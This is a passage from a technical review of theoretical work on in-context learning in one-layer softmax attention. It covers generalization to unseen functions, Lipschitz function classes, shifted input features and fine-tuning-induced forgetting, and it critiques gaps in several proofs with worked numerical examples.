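Studies of related models report similar results. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) analyses the eigenvalues of the corresponding matrix of task vectors and finds no learnable pattern in a direction with eigenvalue zero. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a transformer generalises within the span of its training tasks, even where the training distribution has zero density, but not beyond that span. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context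 Learning* (2026) finds that uneven task covariance causes errors on new tasks.

### Why success on one function proves little

The bound runs from the average over training functions to a single function. The reverse inference fails, because errors can cancel.

Suppose a layer gives the query's own feature a score of 0.2 and two other features 0.4 each. If a function takes the values 0, 1 and −1 on these features, in that order, the prediction is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which is correct. If the last value is 1 instead, the prediction is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.64. The attention scores are the same in both cases, and the first error is zero only because that function happens to be orthogonal to u.

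Testing on more functions does not necessarily reveal that the attention is wrong. This layer also has zero error on the function with the values 1, 1 and 1. In general, a layer can have zero error at a query on K − 1 linearly independent functions while its attention is badly wrong.

Testing the layer on K well-chosen functions is enough to show whether its attention is good. The first function equals 1 on v₁ and 0 elsewhere, the second equals 1 on v₂ and 0 elsewhere, and so on. In the example above, the squared errors are 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16, and their sum, 0.96, equals ‖u‖². A sum this large shows that the attention is poor. If the sum is small, the norm bound limits the error on every other function on the same features. The test also works with averages over many prompts, and it requires no access to the weights or the attention scores.

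### Looking a label up

Every function on K orthonormal features is linear, so the norm bound applies to all of them. Generalizing to an unseen function is a modest achievement here, because a long enough prompt contains all K values of the function, including its value at the query. The layer finds the examples that match the query and copies their label. This procedure is the same for every function, so it also works on functions the layer was never trained on.

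A fixed rule that returns the label of any example identical to the query would have no error on any function and would need no training. The hard part of the theory is therefore the convergence proof, which shows that gradient descent gets close to this rule from a starting point where the layer treats all examples alike. The proof of transfer to new functions then takes only a few lines.

The guarantee does hold for a single function, but only for new labels on inputs seen in training. The layer does not use the pattern of the function's values to infer anything about the function, whereas a person fitting a straight line through three points does.

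In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) found evidence of a similar look-up in language models. They studied three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, that learned to classify sentences from up to twelve examples with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Their main method was to copy internal activations from one prompt into the model's run on a nearly identical prompt and measure how much the answer changed.

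When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt for Qwen3-4B, one of the three models, 86% of the effect on the answer passed through the attention values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, about 82% of the effect passed through the attention keys at the same positions and layers. So the model uses the keys to match the class of the sentence and the values to copy the label, roughly as in the one-layer theory. The matching is more sophisticated than in the theory, because the query sentence does not have to be identical to any example.

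### When labels influence attention

The derivation fails if the attention scores depend on the labels, because the vector u then changes with w. In that case, a small average of ⟨w, u⟩² over the training functions does not bound u for a different function.

A small change to the one-layer model is enough to cause this. The merged key and query matrix originally has an extra row that acts on labels, and Huang and colleagues set it to zero. If that row is a nonzero vector r, the match between example i and the query becomes

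$$
x_i^\top Q\, x_{\text{query}} + y_i \langle r, x_{\text{query}} \rangle .
$$

If ⟨r, x_query⟩ is 0.05 for the layer from the worked example, and each feature appears equally often, the average squared error over normally distributed training functions changes by only a few percent. On the function with the values 3, −1, 2 and 0, the squared error falls from 0.0064 to 0.0047.

Multiplying that function by −100 gives the values −300, 100, −200 and 0. The original layer predicts −292, for a squared error of 64. In the modified layer, nearly all the attention goes to the label of 100, so the prediction is about 99 instead of −300 and the squared error is about 159,000. The norm bound would have implied a squared error of less than 200.

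Training does not necessarily produce such a term. If w and −w are equally likely, their contributions to the gradient with respect to r cancel when r = 0, so exact gradient descent that starts at r = 0 stays there. This is no longer guaranteed if the initial weights are random or the set of training functions is asymmetric.

Deep transformers do not have this restriction, because their first attention layer can mix information about the labels into the representation of each position. Later layers then compute their attention from those representations.

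Gao and Gao observed this kind of influence in Qwen3-4B, where the heads that read the labels depend on a signal indicating whether any label in the prompt has repeated. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, compared with 60–80% with two. In prompts where no label repeated, one of these heads placed 91% of its attention on the first position, where its attention goes by default when there is nothing to copy. In the one-layer theory, by contrast, a single noiseless matching example works as well as many.

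A dependence on repetition is fairly harmless, because it doesn't favour one assignment of labels over another. The meaning of the labels is a bigger problem. When Gao and Gao used words such as "animal" and "food" as labels for the matching classes, all three models strongly preferred the correct answer. When they swapped the two words, the models' preference for the answer supported by the examples fell to nearly zero. The swapped labels would be no harder for a pure look-up, because they just define another function on the same inputs. Gao and Gao traced the influence of word meaning to parts of the network outside the look-up circuit, so a model can contain a working look-up and still fail on an unfamiliar function.

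*The Standardization Trap* (2026) studies the same issue in tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict one column of a table from example rows. It examines whether one set of example weights can account for a model's predictions when the labels change but the features stay fixed. Writing the prediction as a weighted average does not answer this, because the weights may depend on the labels.

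The derivation suggests a simple test that needs only the model's outputs. One can run the model on the same inputs with one set of labels, then another, then their sum. If the third prediction differs from the sum of the first two, no fixed set of weights can produce all three. If the predictions add up for every choice of labels, the error on a linear function has the form ⟨w, u⟩ with u independent of w, and the norm bound applies regardless of the network's internal structure.

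## Nonlinear functions with bounded slope

The convergence theorem for linear functions assumes that a function's values on different features are uncorrelated across training. Li and colleagues replace this assumption with a limit on how steeply each function can change. They also drop the requirement that the features be orthonormal.

On orthonormal features, every function equals a linear one, so allowing nonlinear functions adds nothing by itself. The possible advances are that features can be arranged more freely and that training can use functions whose values are related to one another. The proofs in the October 2025 version of the paper have gaps on both points, but a narrower version of the main result holds.

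### The class of functions

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest rate at which its value can change with its input. A function f belongs to the class if it meets two conditions:

- For any two inputs x and x′, |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most L‖x − x′‖.
- For every feature v_k there is another feature v_m such that |f(v_k) − f(v_m)| is of order L‖v_k − v_m‖.

Li and colleagues call the second condition non-degeneracy. It excludes constant functions and functions much flatter than L allows. All training functions share the same L.

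For example, let a function take the values 0, 1, 1, −1 and −1 on five orthonormal features. Any two of these features are √2 apart and the largest gap between values is 2, so the first condition holds with L = √2. The second condition holds because the value at each feature differs by at least 1 from the value at some other feature.

Each pair of features now only needs to be a distance of order Δ apart, where Δ is a constant, rather than at right angles. Each input equals feature v_k with probability p_k of order 1/K, and the labels have no noise. The model is the same softmax layer, trained from Q = 0.

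### Convergence in two regimes

The first lemma expresses the training loss through the attention scores:

$$
L(Q) = O(L^2 \Delta^2) \cdot \sum_{k} p_k\, \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - \mathrm{Attn}_k)^2 \,\middle|\, \text{the query is } v_k\right].
$$

L(Q) is the loss, and L alone is the Lipschitz constant. The proof rearranges the prediction error as in the gap bound and uses the fact that the gaps between values are at most of order LΔ.

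The convergence times also depend on a number δ. In a prompt of N examples, the share made up by each feature v_k should be within δ of its expected value p_k. If δ is at least √(20K/N), this holds for all features at once with probability at least 1 − 3 exp(−δ²N/25).

Li and colleagues then state two theorems, one for flat functions and one for sharp ones. Constant factors are left out below.

| Regime | Lipschitz constant | Steps until the loss is of order ε² |
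| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | at most 1/(Δδ) | K log(K/ε) / (ηδ²L²Δ²) |
| Sharp | at least 1/(Δδ) | K log(KLΔ/ε) / (ηεδ²L²Δ²) |

Both theorems require N to be at least of order K³ and K, the number of features, to be at least of order 1/ε. The number of features therefore limits the accuracy. With 100 features, ε can't be much smaller than 0.01.

In the flat regime, the own match first rises to about log K at a rate of ηL²Δ²/K per step. The cross matches move in either direction, at most 1/K as fast. According to the proof, the query's own feature then receives all but about δ of the attention, and the own match keeps rising at a rate smaller by a factor of δ².

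The threshold comes from the error that remains after the first phase. If attention falls short by δ, the remaining error is of order δLΔ, which is 1 when L = 1/(Δδ). Steeper functions leave a larger error, and Li and colleagues add a slower phase to remove it.

### Why steepness changes the speed

For orthonormal features, the proof contains exact formulas for the gradient steps that hold for any distribution of functions. Each step adds η times the first quantity to the own match of v_k, and η times the second to its cross match with v_n:

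$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{x_{\text{query}} = v_k\}\, \mathrm{Attn}_k \left(f(v_k) - \hat{y}_{\text{query}}\right)^2\right],
$$

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{x_{\text{query}} = v_k\}\, \mathrm{Attn}_n \left(f(v_k) - \hat{y}_{\text{query}}\right)\left(f(v_n) - \hat{y}_{\text{query}}\right)\right].
$$

The first is never negative, so the own match never falls, whatever the functions are. This extends the same finding for uncorrelated values.

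Both formulas multiply two differences between function values. Doubling every function therefore quadruples the gradient, and training proceeds exactly as if the step size were four times as large. Intuitively, larger differences between labels increase both the error from attending to the wrong example and the change in the prediction when that attention moves.

Larger steps can also overshoot. Suppose four orthonormal features are equally common and the only training function takes the values c, 3c, −2c and −2c on them. For the query v₁, the correct answer is c, and equal attention gives 0. By the second formula, the query's match with v₂ initially rises three times as fast as its match with v₁, because attention to the label 3c raises the prediction fastest.

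With c = 1 and η = 1, the first step moves the prediction from 0 to 0.29, toward the correct answer of 1. With c = 10 and the same η, the first step moves it from 0 to about 30, past the correct answer of 10. The squared error rises from 100 to 400, and the attention on v₁ becomes so small that the next gradient is tiny. With a step size 100 times smaller, training would match the first case exactly, apart from the scale of the labels.

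Steepness speeds up learning only if the step size stays the same. Neither theorem specifies how small the step size η must be, but Li and colleagues say the sharp regime is slower because it needs smaller steps.

### From attention to an unseen function

Proposition 1 is the paper's claim about unseen functions. Once the training loss is of order ε², the shortfall 1 − Attn_k for a query v_k is at most of order ε. The squared error on any given function in the class, whether or not it appeared in training, is then at most of order ε².

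The proof in the appendix takes the size of the shortfall from the analysis of training and then applies the gap bound to the new function f. Because f belongs to the class, each gap is at most L times the distance between two features, which gives

$$
\left(\hat{y}_{\text{query}} - f(v_k)\right)^2 \le C\, L^2 \Delta^2\, (1 - \mathrm{Attn}_k)^2,
$$

where C is a constant that depends on how unequal the distances between features are.

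Class membership matters only for the size of the gaps, and only through the first condition. Non-degeneracy does not affect the transfer to new functions. For example, the layer predicts a constant function perfectly, even though constant functions lie outside the class. Non-degeneracy is supposed to guarantee that training concentrates attention.

The paper's final expression leaves out the factor L²Δ². This is harmless when LΔ is a moderate constant, but LΔ can be large for functions that change sharply. For example, if L = 10, the features are √2 apart (Δ = √2) and the shortfall is 0.01, the bound on the squared error is 0.02 with the factor, compared with 0.0001 without it.

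### Low loss without concentrated attention

The main text gives a shorter argument for the shortfall, directly from the loss. This argument requires a two-sided estimate, in which a large shortfall always produces a large loss. The first lemma gives only an upper bound, because gaps with opposite signs can cancel.

The cancellation can occur on every training function at once. For example, with five equally common orthonormal features, each training function could take the values 0, c, c, −c and −c on them, where c varies between 1 and 2 across functions. All of these functions meet both conditions of the class, up to constant factors.

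Equal attention predicts 0 for the query v₁, which is correct for every c. Both gradient formulas contain the factor f(v₁) − ŷ, so both are zero. If the features appear equally often in every prompt, the score of v₁ therefore stays at 0.2 throughout training. On the other four queries, training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

A function with the values 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 also belongs to the class. On this function, the layer predicts 0.8 for the query v₁ instead of 0, so the squared error is 0.64 even though the training loss is nearly zero. With more features, the same construction keeps the score of v₁ near 1/K, and the error is larger.

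Proposition 1 is therefore false for some training distributions that the paper allows. Non-degeneracy restricts each function separately, but attention depends on how the values vary together across functions. The proposition fails in the example because all the training functions are multiples of one function. The smallest-eigenvalue condition from the previous section rules this out.

The appendix's analysis of training doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on the same assumption that f(v_k) − ŷ is of order (1 − Attn_k)LΔ. Non-degeneracy guarantees only one large gap per feature, and one large gap among 100 features would contribute little to the initial error, even without cancellation.

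### The convergence times

Other steps affect how long training takes. In Lemma 4, Li and colleagues treat the own feature's attention score as a constant independent of K during the first phase, although it starts near 1/K. With the correct starting value, the own match initially rises at a rate of order ηL²Δ²/K², so the first phase takes about K times as long as they state. Huang and colleagues' bound for linear functions includes the same extra factor of K.

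The correction is more serious for the cross matches, because the stated upper bound on them is also of order ηL²Δ²/K². It therefore no longer follows that the own match rises faster than they do. In the example with values c, 3c, −2c and −2c, a cross match does rise faster. Huang and colleagues can exclude this because uncorrelated function values make the cross matches rise much more slowly.

The role of δ is also doubtful. If all features are equally common, the query's own feature gets only about half the attention when its match reaches log K, even if every feature appears equally often in the prompt and δ is zero. Lemma 5 derives a shortfall of order δ by treating as small a quantity that the proof has already defined as roughly constant.

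The threshold at 1/(Δδ) appears to be a product of the proof and not a property of training, for two reasons. First, longer prompts permit a smaller δ, and with the smallest permitted value the flat-regime time becomes N log(K/ε) / (20ηL²Δ²). Doubling the prompt length would then double the training time, although the layer's predictions depend only on the proportions of the features. Second, δ can be any number above √(20K/N), so the same functions can count as flat under one choice of δ and sharp under another.

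A different problem arises in the late phase, where the gradient on the own match is proportional to the square of the shortfall and so shrinks as attention concentrates. Lemma 7 keeps the shortfall at order δ throughout the second phase, which gives the flat regime a time that grows only with log(1/ε). But Lemma 8 has the shortfall end at order εδ.

According to the flat-regime theorem, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 with 10,000 features would lengthen training by about a third. With uncorrelated values, however, the formula for the own match implies that the same reduction makes the final phase about 10,000 times as long. The own match has little left to rise in this phase, but it rises more and more slowly. For 100 features and a loss of 0.0001, the exact formula that Deng and colleagues derive for linear functions gives an own match of only 8.8.

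In the sharp regime, Lemma 9 states that the gradient is proportional to ε, but its proof derives ε². Using the derived value changes the factor 1/ε in the convergence time to 1/ε². The bound on the shortfall is also the same at the start and end of this extra phase, so it does not establish that the phase reduces the shortfall. The proof of the sharp-regime theorem then drops the factor L²Δ² from the loss, even though that factor defines the regime.

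### Features that are merely separated

The claim about general features fails because the gradient calculation is valid only if the features are orthonormal. It replaces the inner product of two features with 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are different.

No proof can succeed using separation alone. For example, suppose K − 1 features are orthonormal and the last feature, m, is their average. The orthonormal features are √2 apart, and m is slightly less than 1 from each of them, so all distances are of the same order.

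An example's match with the query is a linear function of the example's input. The match for m is therefore the average of the matches for the other features, whatever Q is. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of m's match is at most the average of the exponentials of the other matches. If all features appear equally often, m receives at most 1/K of the attention, even when it is the query.

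A function that equals 1 at m and 0 at the other features has a Lipschitz constant near 1. For the query m, the correct answer is 1, but the layer predicts at most 1/K regardless of training.

Features of equal length avoid this obstacle because each one has a larger inner product with itself than with any other. A large multiple of the identity matrix then concentrates attention. The proof does not establish whether gradient descent finds such a matrix.

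### A version that holds

The bound on a single function's error holds despite all of these problems, because it assumes only that attention is concentrated and the function is Lipschitz. It still needs a valid guarantee that attention concentrates, which the theorem of Huang and colleagues can provide.

Suppose the features are orthonormal and the training functions have uncorrelated values with mean zero and variance L². These are the functions from the linear theorem multiplied by L. Since scaling the functions by L is equivalent to scaling the step size by L², that theorem applies with step size ηL² and a target loss of ε²/L². The number of steps until the actual loss is within ε² of its minimum is then at most of order

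$$
\frac{K^2 \log K}{\eta L^2} + \frac{K \log(KL/\varepsilon)}{\eta\, \varepsilon^2}.
$$

At that point the squared shortfall is at most of order ε²/L², except on very rare prompts. The bound then gives a squared error of order ε² on any function with Lipschitz constant L, including functions never seen in training. This is the conclusion of Proposition 1, which requires the same extra assumptions as the linear theorem.

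Some functions in the original class fit these assumptions almost exactly. If each training function equals L on a random half of the features and −L on the rest, the loss differs from the uncorrelated case only by a factor of K/(K − 1).

This version has no threshold between flat and sharp functions. Steepness L shortens the first phase by a factor of L² but affects the second only through a logarithm. Attention concentrates faster for steeper functions, but misplaced attention also adds more to the loss, and the two effects cancel.

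### Training curves for exponentials and quadratics

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of small network as Huang and colleagues, again for 400 passes over 300 prompts. Each prompt had 100 examples, and the inputs were four features in 15 dimensions, a distance of Δ = 3 apart.

The functions are c·exp(x + 0.5) in the main text, where c is a random multiplier with lower limit L, but the appendix calls the family trigonometric. L was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 in the flat regime and 1, 1.5 or 2 in the sharp regime.

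| Lower limit L | Early loss | Later loss | Near-zero loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about 1.0 after 40 passes | steady decline | after 250 passes |
| 1 | about 0.6 after 30 passes | about 0.1 after 110 passes | after 200 passes |

Training was faster for larger L, as the theorems predict, but the size of the speedup is harder to reconcile with a training time proportional to 1/L², which would fall a hundredfold when L increases tenfold. However, the paper gives only the lower limit of c, so the functions may not have become ten times as steep.

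The experiment can't test the threshold closely either. With four features and 100 examples per prompt, the smallest permitted δ is 0.89. The balance condition then allows each feature to appear between −64 and 114 times, so it doesn't restrict the prompts.

In the attention maps, the score of the query's own feature approached 1 for all four features, before pass 300 with L = 0.1 and before pass 200 with L = 1. According to the formula, the training functions are all multiples of one function, so the one-layer theory does not require attention this concentrated for a low loss. The result is reasonable evidence that gradient descent can favour concentrated attention even when the training functions don't require it.

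The second experiment used random quadratic functions, f(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx, where the entries of A and b were normally distributed with standard deviation L/d. The inputs came from a continuous normal distribution in d = 30 dimensions, so a query would practically never coincide with an example. Li and colleagues used 500 prompts with 150 examples each and averaged the loss over 30 runs. They again found two phases for small L, three for large L, and faster convergence as L increased.

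A quadratic function in 30 dimensions has 495 free coefficients, so 150 examples can't determine it. Even an ideal predictor would have substantial error on a new quadratic of this kind. If the loss on the 500 training prompts fell close to zero, the network must have fitted those prompts individually.

Both experiments report losses and attention during training but not the error on held-out functions, so they don't test Proposition 1. A direct test would freeze the trained network and measure its error on functions that assign the same features a different pattern of values, such as a high value on one feature and equal low values on the rest. New values of c would be a much weaker test, because they only rescale a function the network was trained on.

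## New input features: where the guarantee stops

Huang and colleagues make their claim about unseen functions only for prompts whose inputs come from the training distribution. Deng and colleagues drop that condition. They train the same softmax layer on orthonormal features v₁, …, v_K, freeze it, and test it on a different orthonormal set u₁, …, u_K. The weight vectors follow a standard normal distribution in both stages, so function values have the same distribution on the new features as on the old ones.

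To get exact formulas, Deng and colleagues let every feature appear equally often in each prompt. They stop training when each feature contributes ε/K to the loss, and argue that long prompts of randomly drawn features behave almost identically.

### What training leaves in Q

For a query u_k, the relevant numbers are again the own match and the cross matches, now evaluated on the new features:

$$
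\alpha_k = u_k^\top Q\, u_k, \qquad \beta_{n,k} = u_n^\top Q\, u_k .
$$

Deng and colleagues call them α-type and β-type attention weights. Their values depend on the trained matrix, which has a simple form. By symmetry, every old feature ends training with the same own match and the same cross matches. Let c be the lead of the own match over a cross match. Gradient descent from Q = 0 adds nothing outside the space that the old features span, so

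$$
Q = c\,\big(P - \bar v \bar v^\top\big), \qquad \bar v = \frac{v_1 + \dots + v_K}{\sqrt K}, \qquad e^{c} = (K-1)\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{2(K-1)\varepsilon}} - 1\right),
$$

where P projects a vector onto the training space and v̄ is the mean training direction, scaled to length one. The layer therefore ignores two parts of any input: the part outside the training space and the part along v̄. Every old feature has the same component along v̄, so that component can't help to tell them apart.

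Substituting Q into the definitions gives the main theorem:

$$
\alpha_k = c\left(\|P u_k\|^2 - \langle u_k, \bar v\rangle^2\right), \qquad \beta_{n,k} = c\left(\langle P u_n, P u_k\rangle - \langle u_n, \bar v\rangle \langle u_k, \bar v\rangle\right).
$$

The first term in each bracket measures overlap with the training space, and the second removes the mean direction. The loss at query u_k is then

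$$
L_{u_k} = \frac{\left(\sum_{n\neq k} e^{\beta_{n,k}}\right)^2 + \sum_{n \neq k} e^{2\beta_{n,k}}}{2K\left(e^{\alpha_k} + \sum_{n\neq k} e^{\beta_{n,k}}\right)^2}.
$$

This is the earlier expression in squared attention scores, with the softmax written out. The factor 1/K is the chance that the query is u_k.

The norm bound still limits the error on a single function to ‖w‖² times the loss on the new features, but that loss may no longer be small.

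The matrix cI, a multiple of the identity, is a better solution than the one gradient descent reaches from zero. It gives the old features the same lead c, and hence exactly the same attention scores and training loss, but it would also give a lead of c on every other orthonormal set.

### Rotating two features

With K = 2 and ε = 0.01, the trained layer gives the query's own feature a score of 0.9, and the average squared error is 0.02. If both features rotate by the same angle within their plane, so that u₁ moves from v₁ toward v₂ and u₂ from v₂ toward −v₁, the formulas give the following scores and errors.

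| Angle | Own score, query u₁ | Squared error, query u₁ | Own score, query u₂ | Squared error, query u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 22.5° | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.93 | 0.009 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 67.5° | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 45 degrees, u₁ equals v̄. All its matches are zero, so the layer splits its attention evenly when u₁ is the query. The layer does as well on the query u₂ as it did in training. If a function has the value 3 on u₁ and −1 on u₂, the layer predicts 1 for u₁, a squared error of 4, and −0.6 for u₂, a squared error of 0.16.

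At 67.5 degrees the layer does worse than even attention on u₁, because it prefers the wrong example.

In the last row, a 90-degree rotation makes the new features v₂ and −v₁. These are the old features with one sign reversed, yet the layer fails on both queries. Reversing both signs would have done no harm, because each match multiplies two features and the signs cancel.

### Inside and outside the training space

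When there are many features, a shift inside the training space can ruin the prediction for one query while hardly affecting the average error. Suppose the new features span the same space as the old ones, and let s_k be the component of u_k along v̄. The own match then exceeds the cross match with u_n by c(1 − s_k² + s_k s_n). The squares of the s_k add up to 1, so only a few features can have large components. If one of 100 features equals v̄, the query with that feature gets even attention, and the other 99 keep the lead they had in training.

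A shift out of the space can affect every query. If each old feature is tilted by an angle θ toward its own new direction, orthogonal to everything used in training, all matches shrink by a factor of cos²θ, and so does the lead. With four features and ε = 0.01, the average squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.21 at 45 degrees and 0.45 at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees the new space is orthogonal to the old one, so every match is zero. Every query then gets the plain average of the labels, and the error is 0.75, the same as for an untrained layer.

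Under a partial tilt, training to a lower loss reduces the error on the tilted features, but slowly. For small training error ε, that error is of order ε^(cos²θ). At a tilt of 45 degrees, cutting the training error a hundredfold cuts the error on the tilted features only about tenfold.

Label noise limits even this. Deng and colleagues show that noise changes only c, not the geometry. By their formula for the best attention score, c can't exceed log(1 + N/σ²) for prompts with N examples and noise variance σ², however long training lasts. Perfect concentration would lose the benefit of averaging the noise over several features.

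Another remedy is to change the attention temperature, a number that divides all matches before the softmax. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) finds, for an approximate form of softmax attention, that a suitable temperature can substantially improve predictions after a shift, although the model still fails under some conditions. In Deng and colleagues' layer, a lower temperature multiplies every lead by the same factor. This corrects a uniform tilt, but it leaves a zero lead at zero and makes a negative lead more negative.

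For linear attention, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the test error when the covariance of the inputs changes.

### Simulations and text classifiers

Deng and colleagues first simulated their own setting with K = 4 features in d = 8 dimensions and ε = 0.01. They rotated all the features in the plane of the first two coordinate axes. The error on the rotated features stayed above the training error throughout, but at large angles it fell, rose and fell again as the angle increased. The results agree with the theorem, as expected, because the simulation satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

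In small standard transformers of various depths, the error rose steadily up to 180 degrees for some rotation directions and had two peaks for others. Deng and colleagues explain the two-peaked pattern with a feature that rotates toward an unused direction, so that its own match follows cos²θ. This explains why the error can come back down, but it predicts only one peak, at 90 degrees.

The tests on real text are further from the theory because they don't involve in-context learning. They use BERT-base, a 12-layer text encoder, as an ordinary classifier with no examples in its input.

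In the first test, BERT judged whether two sentences from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) meant the same thing. Deng and colleagues rotated 256 of the 768 hidden dimensions just before the last layer, choosing either those the final classifier depended on most or those it depended on least. The two choices produced the same two patterns as in the small transformers. The similarity is real, but a theory that allows both a steady rise and a double peak is hard to contradict with a single curve.

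The second test used natural shifts. Deng and colleagues trained BERT on the fiction part of MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They tested it on four other MNLI genres and, for the large shift, on a separate collection called SNLI. They sorted the test data by how similar each text's embedding was to the average fiction embedding. As the similarity fell, the error rose for government, telephone and *Slate* magazine texts, fluctuated for travel texts, and fell, rose and fell again on SNLI.

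The match with the theorem is weaker than it looks. In the one-layer model, a feature equal to the mean training direction is among the worst possible queries, but in three of the four genres, the texts closest to the training mean had the lowest error. Similarity to an average embedding evidently doesn't measure the overlaps in the theorem.

### Fine-tuning on the new features

The obvious response to a shift is to train further on the new features. Deng and colleagues prove that gradient descent then reaches the target loss on all of them in a polynomial number of steps, provided each u_k overlaps only with its counterpart v_k. This overlap, γ_k, may be negative.

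The same steps change the matches among the old features. If fine-tuning raises the own match of u_k by Δ_k and lowers its cross match with u_n by Λ_{n,k}, then

$$
v_k^\top Q\, v_k \ \text{rises by}\ \gamma_k^2 \Delta_k, \qquad v_n^\top Q\, v_k \ \text{falls by}\ \gamma_k \gamma_n \Lambda_{n,k}.
$$

During fine-tuning, an old feature's match with itself can only rise. Its match with another feature falls when γ_k and γ_n have the same sign but rises when their signs differ, which shifts some attention to a wrong feature. Fine-tuning can therefore improve performance on the old features or cause forgetting, meaning a higher loss on them than before.

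With two features, the lead for the old query v_k changes by γ_k(γ₁ + γ₂)Δ_k. If γ₁ = 1, γ₂ = −0.5 and ε = 0.01, the average squared error for v₂ rises from 0.02 to about 0.035, while the error for v₁ drops below 0.01. For more features, Deng and colleagues show that the loss on v_k falls at every step if no other feature has an overlap with the opposite sign and at least the same magnitude. The loss rises at every step if all the other overlaps have the opposite sign and a larger magnitude.

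The 45-degree rotation doesn't meet their condition, because each new feature overlaps with both old ones, but the calculation is still possible. Fine-tuning increases the query u₁'s attention to u₁ and reduces its attention to u₂, and the difference u₁ − u₂ points along v₁. The old query v₂ overlaps with u₁, so some of its attention now goes to v₁. With small steps, the error for v₂ rises from 0.02 to about 0.09 by the time both new queries reach the target, while the error for v₁ falls to about 0.002. The increase for v₂ was avoidable, since cI would work for both feature sets.

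In simulations with γ₁ = 1, performance on the old features got worse when γ₂ was close to −1 and improved when γ₂ was slightly negative or positive. With a one-layer standard transformer, performance on those features got worse at γ₂ = −0.75 and improved at 0, as the theory predicts. It also got worse at 0.75, where the theory predicts improvement.

After BERT's last layer was fine-tuned on rotated hidden states, the model's loss on the original paraphrase data was highest for rotations near 180 degrees and lowest around 90. In the genre test, forgetting increased with the shift for the same three MNLI genres and for SNLI. Deng and colleagues suggest choosing or reweighting fine-tuning data by its similarity to the original data, which seems sensible whether or not their theory explains the results.

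*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) studies fine-tuning with a different aim, which is to teach a linear-attention model to answer a task without any examples in the prompt. Updating all the attention parameters can damage in-context learning, but updating only the value matrix preserves it. Updating only the value matrix can't adapt the softmax layer to new features, because the matches depend on Q, not on the value matrix.

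### New patterns built from old ones

In *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove a positive result about new inputs. They study binary classification tasks. Each input is the sum of one of K relevant patterns and a random multiple of an irrelevant one. All patterns are orthogonal and have equal length. In each task, inputs with one particular relevant pattern are labeled +1, inputs with a second are labeled −1, and inputs with any other relevant pattern get random labels.

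The model has a softmax attention layer followed by a small neural network, and training changes both. Training needs only K of the K(K − 1) possible tasks, as long as each pattern receives each label equally often.

The theorem also covers tasks on new relevant patterns. These must be orthogonal to one another and have the same length as the old ones, and each must be a combination of old relevant patterns with coefficients that add up to at least 1. The new irrelevant patterns must be combinations of the old irrelevant ones. Under these conditions the test loss is of order ε.

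| | Deng and colleagues | Li, Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Predict a number | Choose one of two labels |
| What training changes | Q | Attention matrices and a hidden layer |
| Starting point | Q = 0 | Query, key and value matrices at a small multiple of the identity |
| New features | Any orthonormal set | Orthogonal combinations of old patterns, with coefficient sums of at least 1 |
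| Result | Exact loss, from very low to worse than even attention | Loss of order ε |

The two results seem at first to conflict. For patterns of length one, the coefficient sum is √K times the component along the mean direction v̄. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore require new patterns to have at least as large a component along v̄ as the old ones, but Deng and colleagues' layer fails in that direction.

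The orthogonality of the new patterns removes most of the conflict between the two results. The squared components of these patterns along v̄ add up to at most 1, so if there are K new patterns and every coefficient sum is at least 1, every sum must equal 1. Deng and colleagues' formula then gives all queries the same lead as in training, and the two results agree. The 45-degree rotation falls outside the positive theorem because its coefficient sums are √2 and 0. A space orthogonal to the old one also falls outside it because its features aren't combinations of old patterns.

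When there are fewer new patterns than old ones, a new pattern can meet the condition and still have only a small lead. For example, two new patterns could be built from 100 old ones, the first lying almost along v̄ and the second with a coefficient sum of exactly 1. Both meet the condition, but the first would have a lead of only 0.11c in Deng and colleagues' layer.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that attention still concentrates in such cases. Their proof treats cross matches as negligible because each is at most on the order of 1/K times an own match. But a pattern that mixes all K old ones involves about K² cross matches, which together can cancel the own matches. Every training input contains exactly one relevant pattern, so gradient descent never changes how the key matrix acts on v̄, and the match for a pattern near v̄ can hardly grow. The theorem therefore probably needs a further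 condition when K is large.

Their proof requires a condition on the coefficient sum because of the hidden layer. The neurons that matter respond to the average of the relevant patterns as well as to the label, so a new pattern with too small a component along that average may not activate them enough. Deng and colleagues' layer doesn't need this condition because it has no such neurons.

Misplaced attention also harms classification less than regression. In the four-feature case tilted by 45 degrees, 61% of the attention goes to the right examples. That can be enough to choose between two labels, even though the squared error is already ten times its training value.

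Li, Wang and colleagues tested the condition on a three-layer version of GPT-2 with six old relevant patterns and three new ones. They varied the coefficient sum of one new pattern and kept the other two at √2. The classification error stayed below 1% when the varied sum was at least 1 and rose when it was smaller. They take this as evidence that the condition is necessary, though they varied only one pattern in one family of combinations.

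## Queries that match no example in the prompt

The model can look up a label only if the query's input also appears among the examples. When inputs come from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere, the chance of an exact match is zero however long the prompt is. The model then has to interpolate, estimating the function at the query from its values at the example inputs. No method can do this accurately for every function, so accuracy on an unseen function depends on some property it shares with the training functions.

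### Attention as a local average

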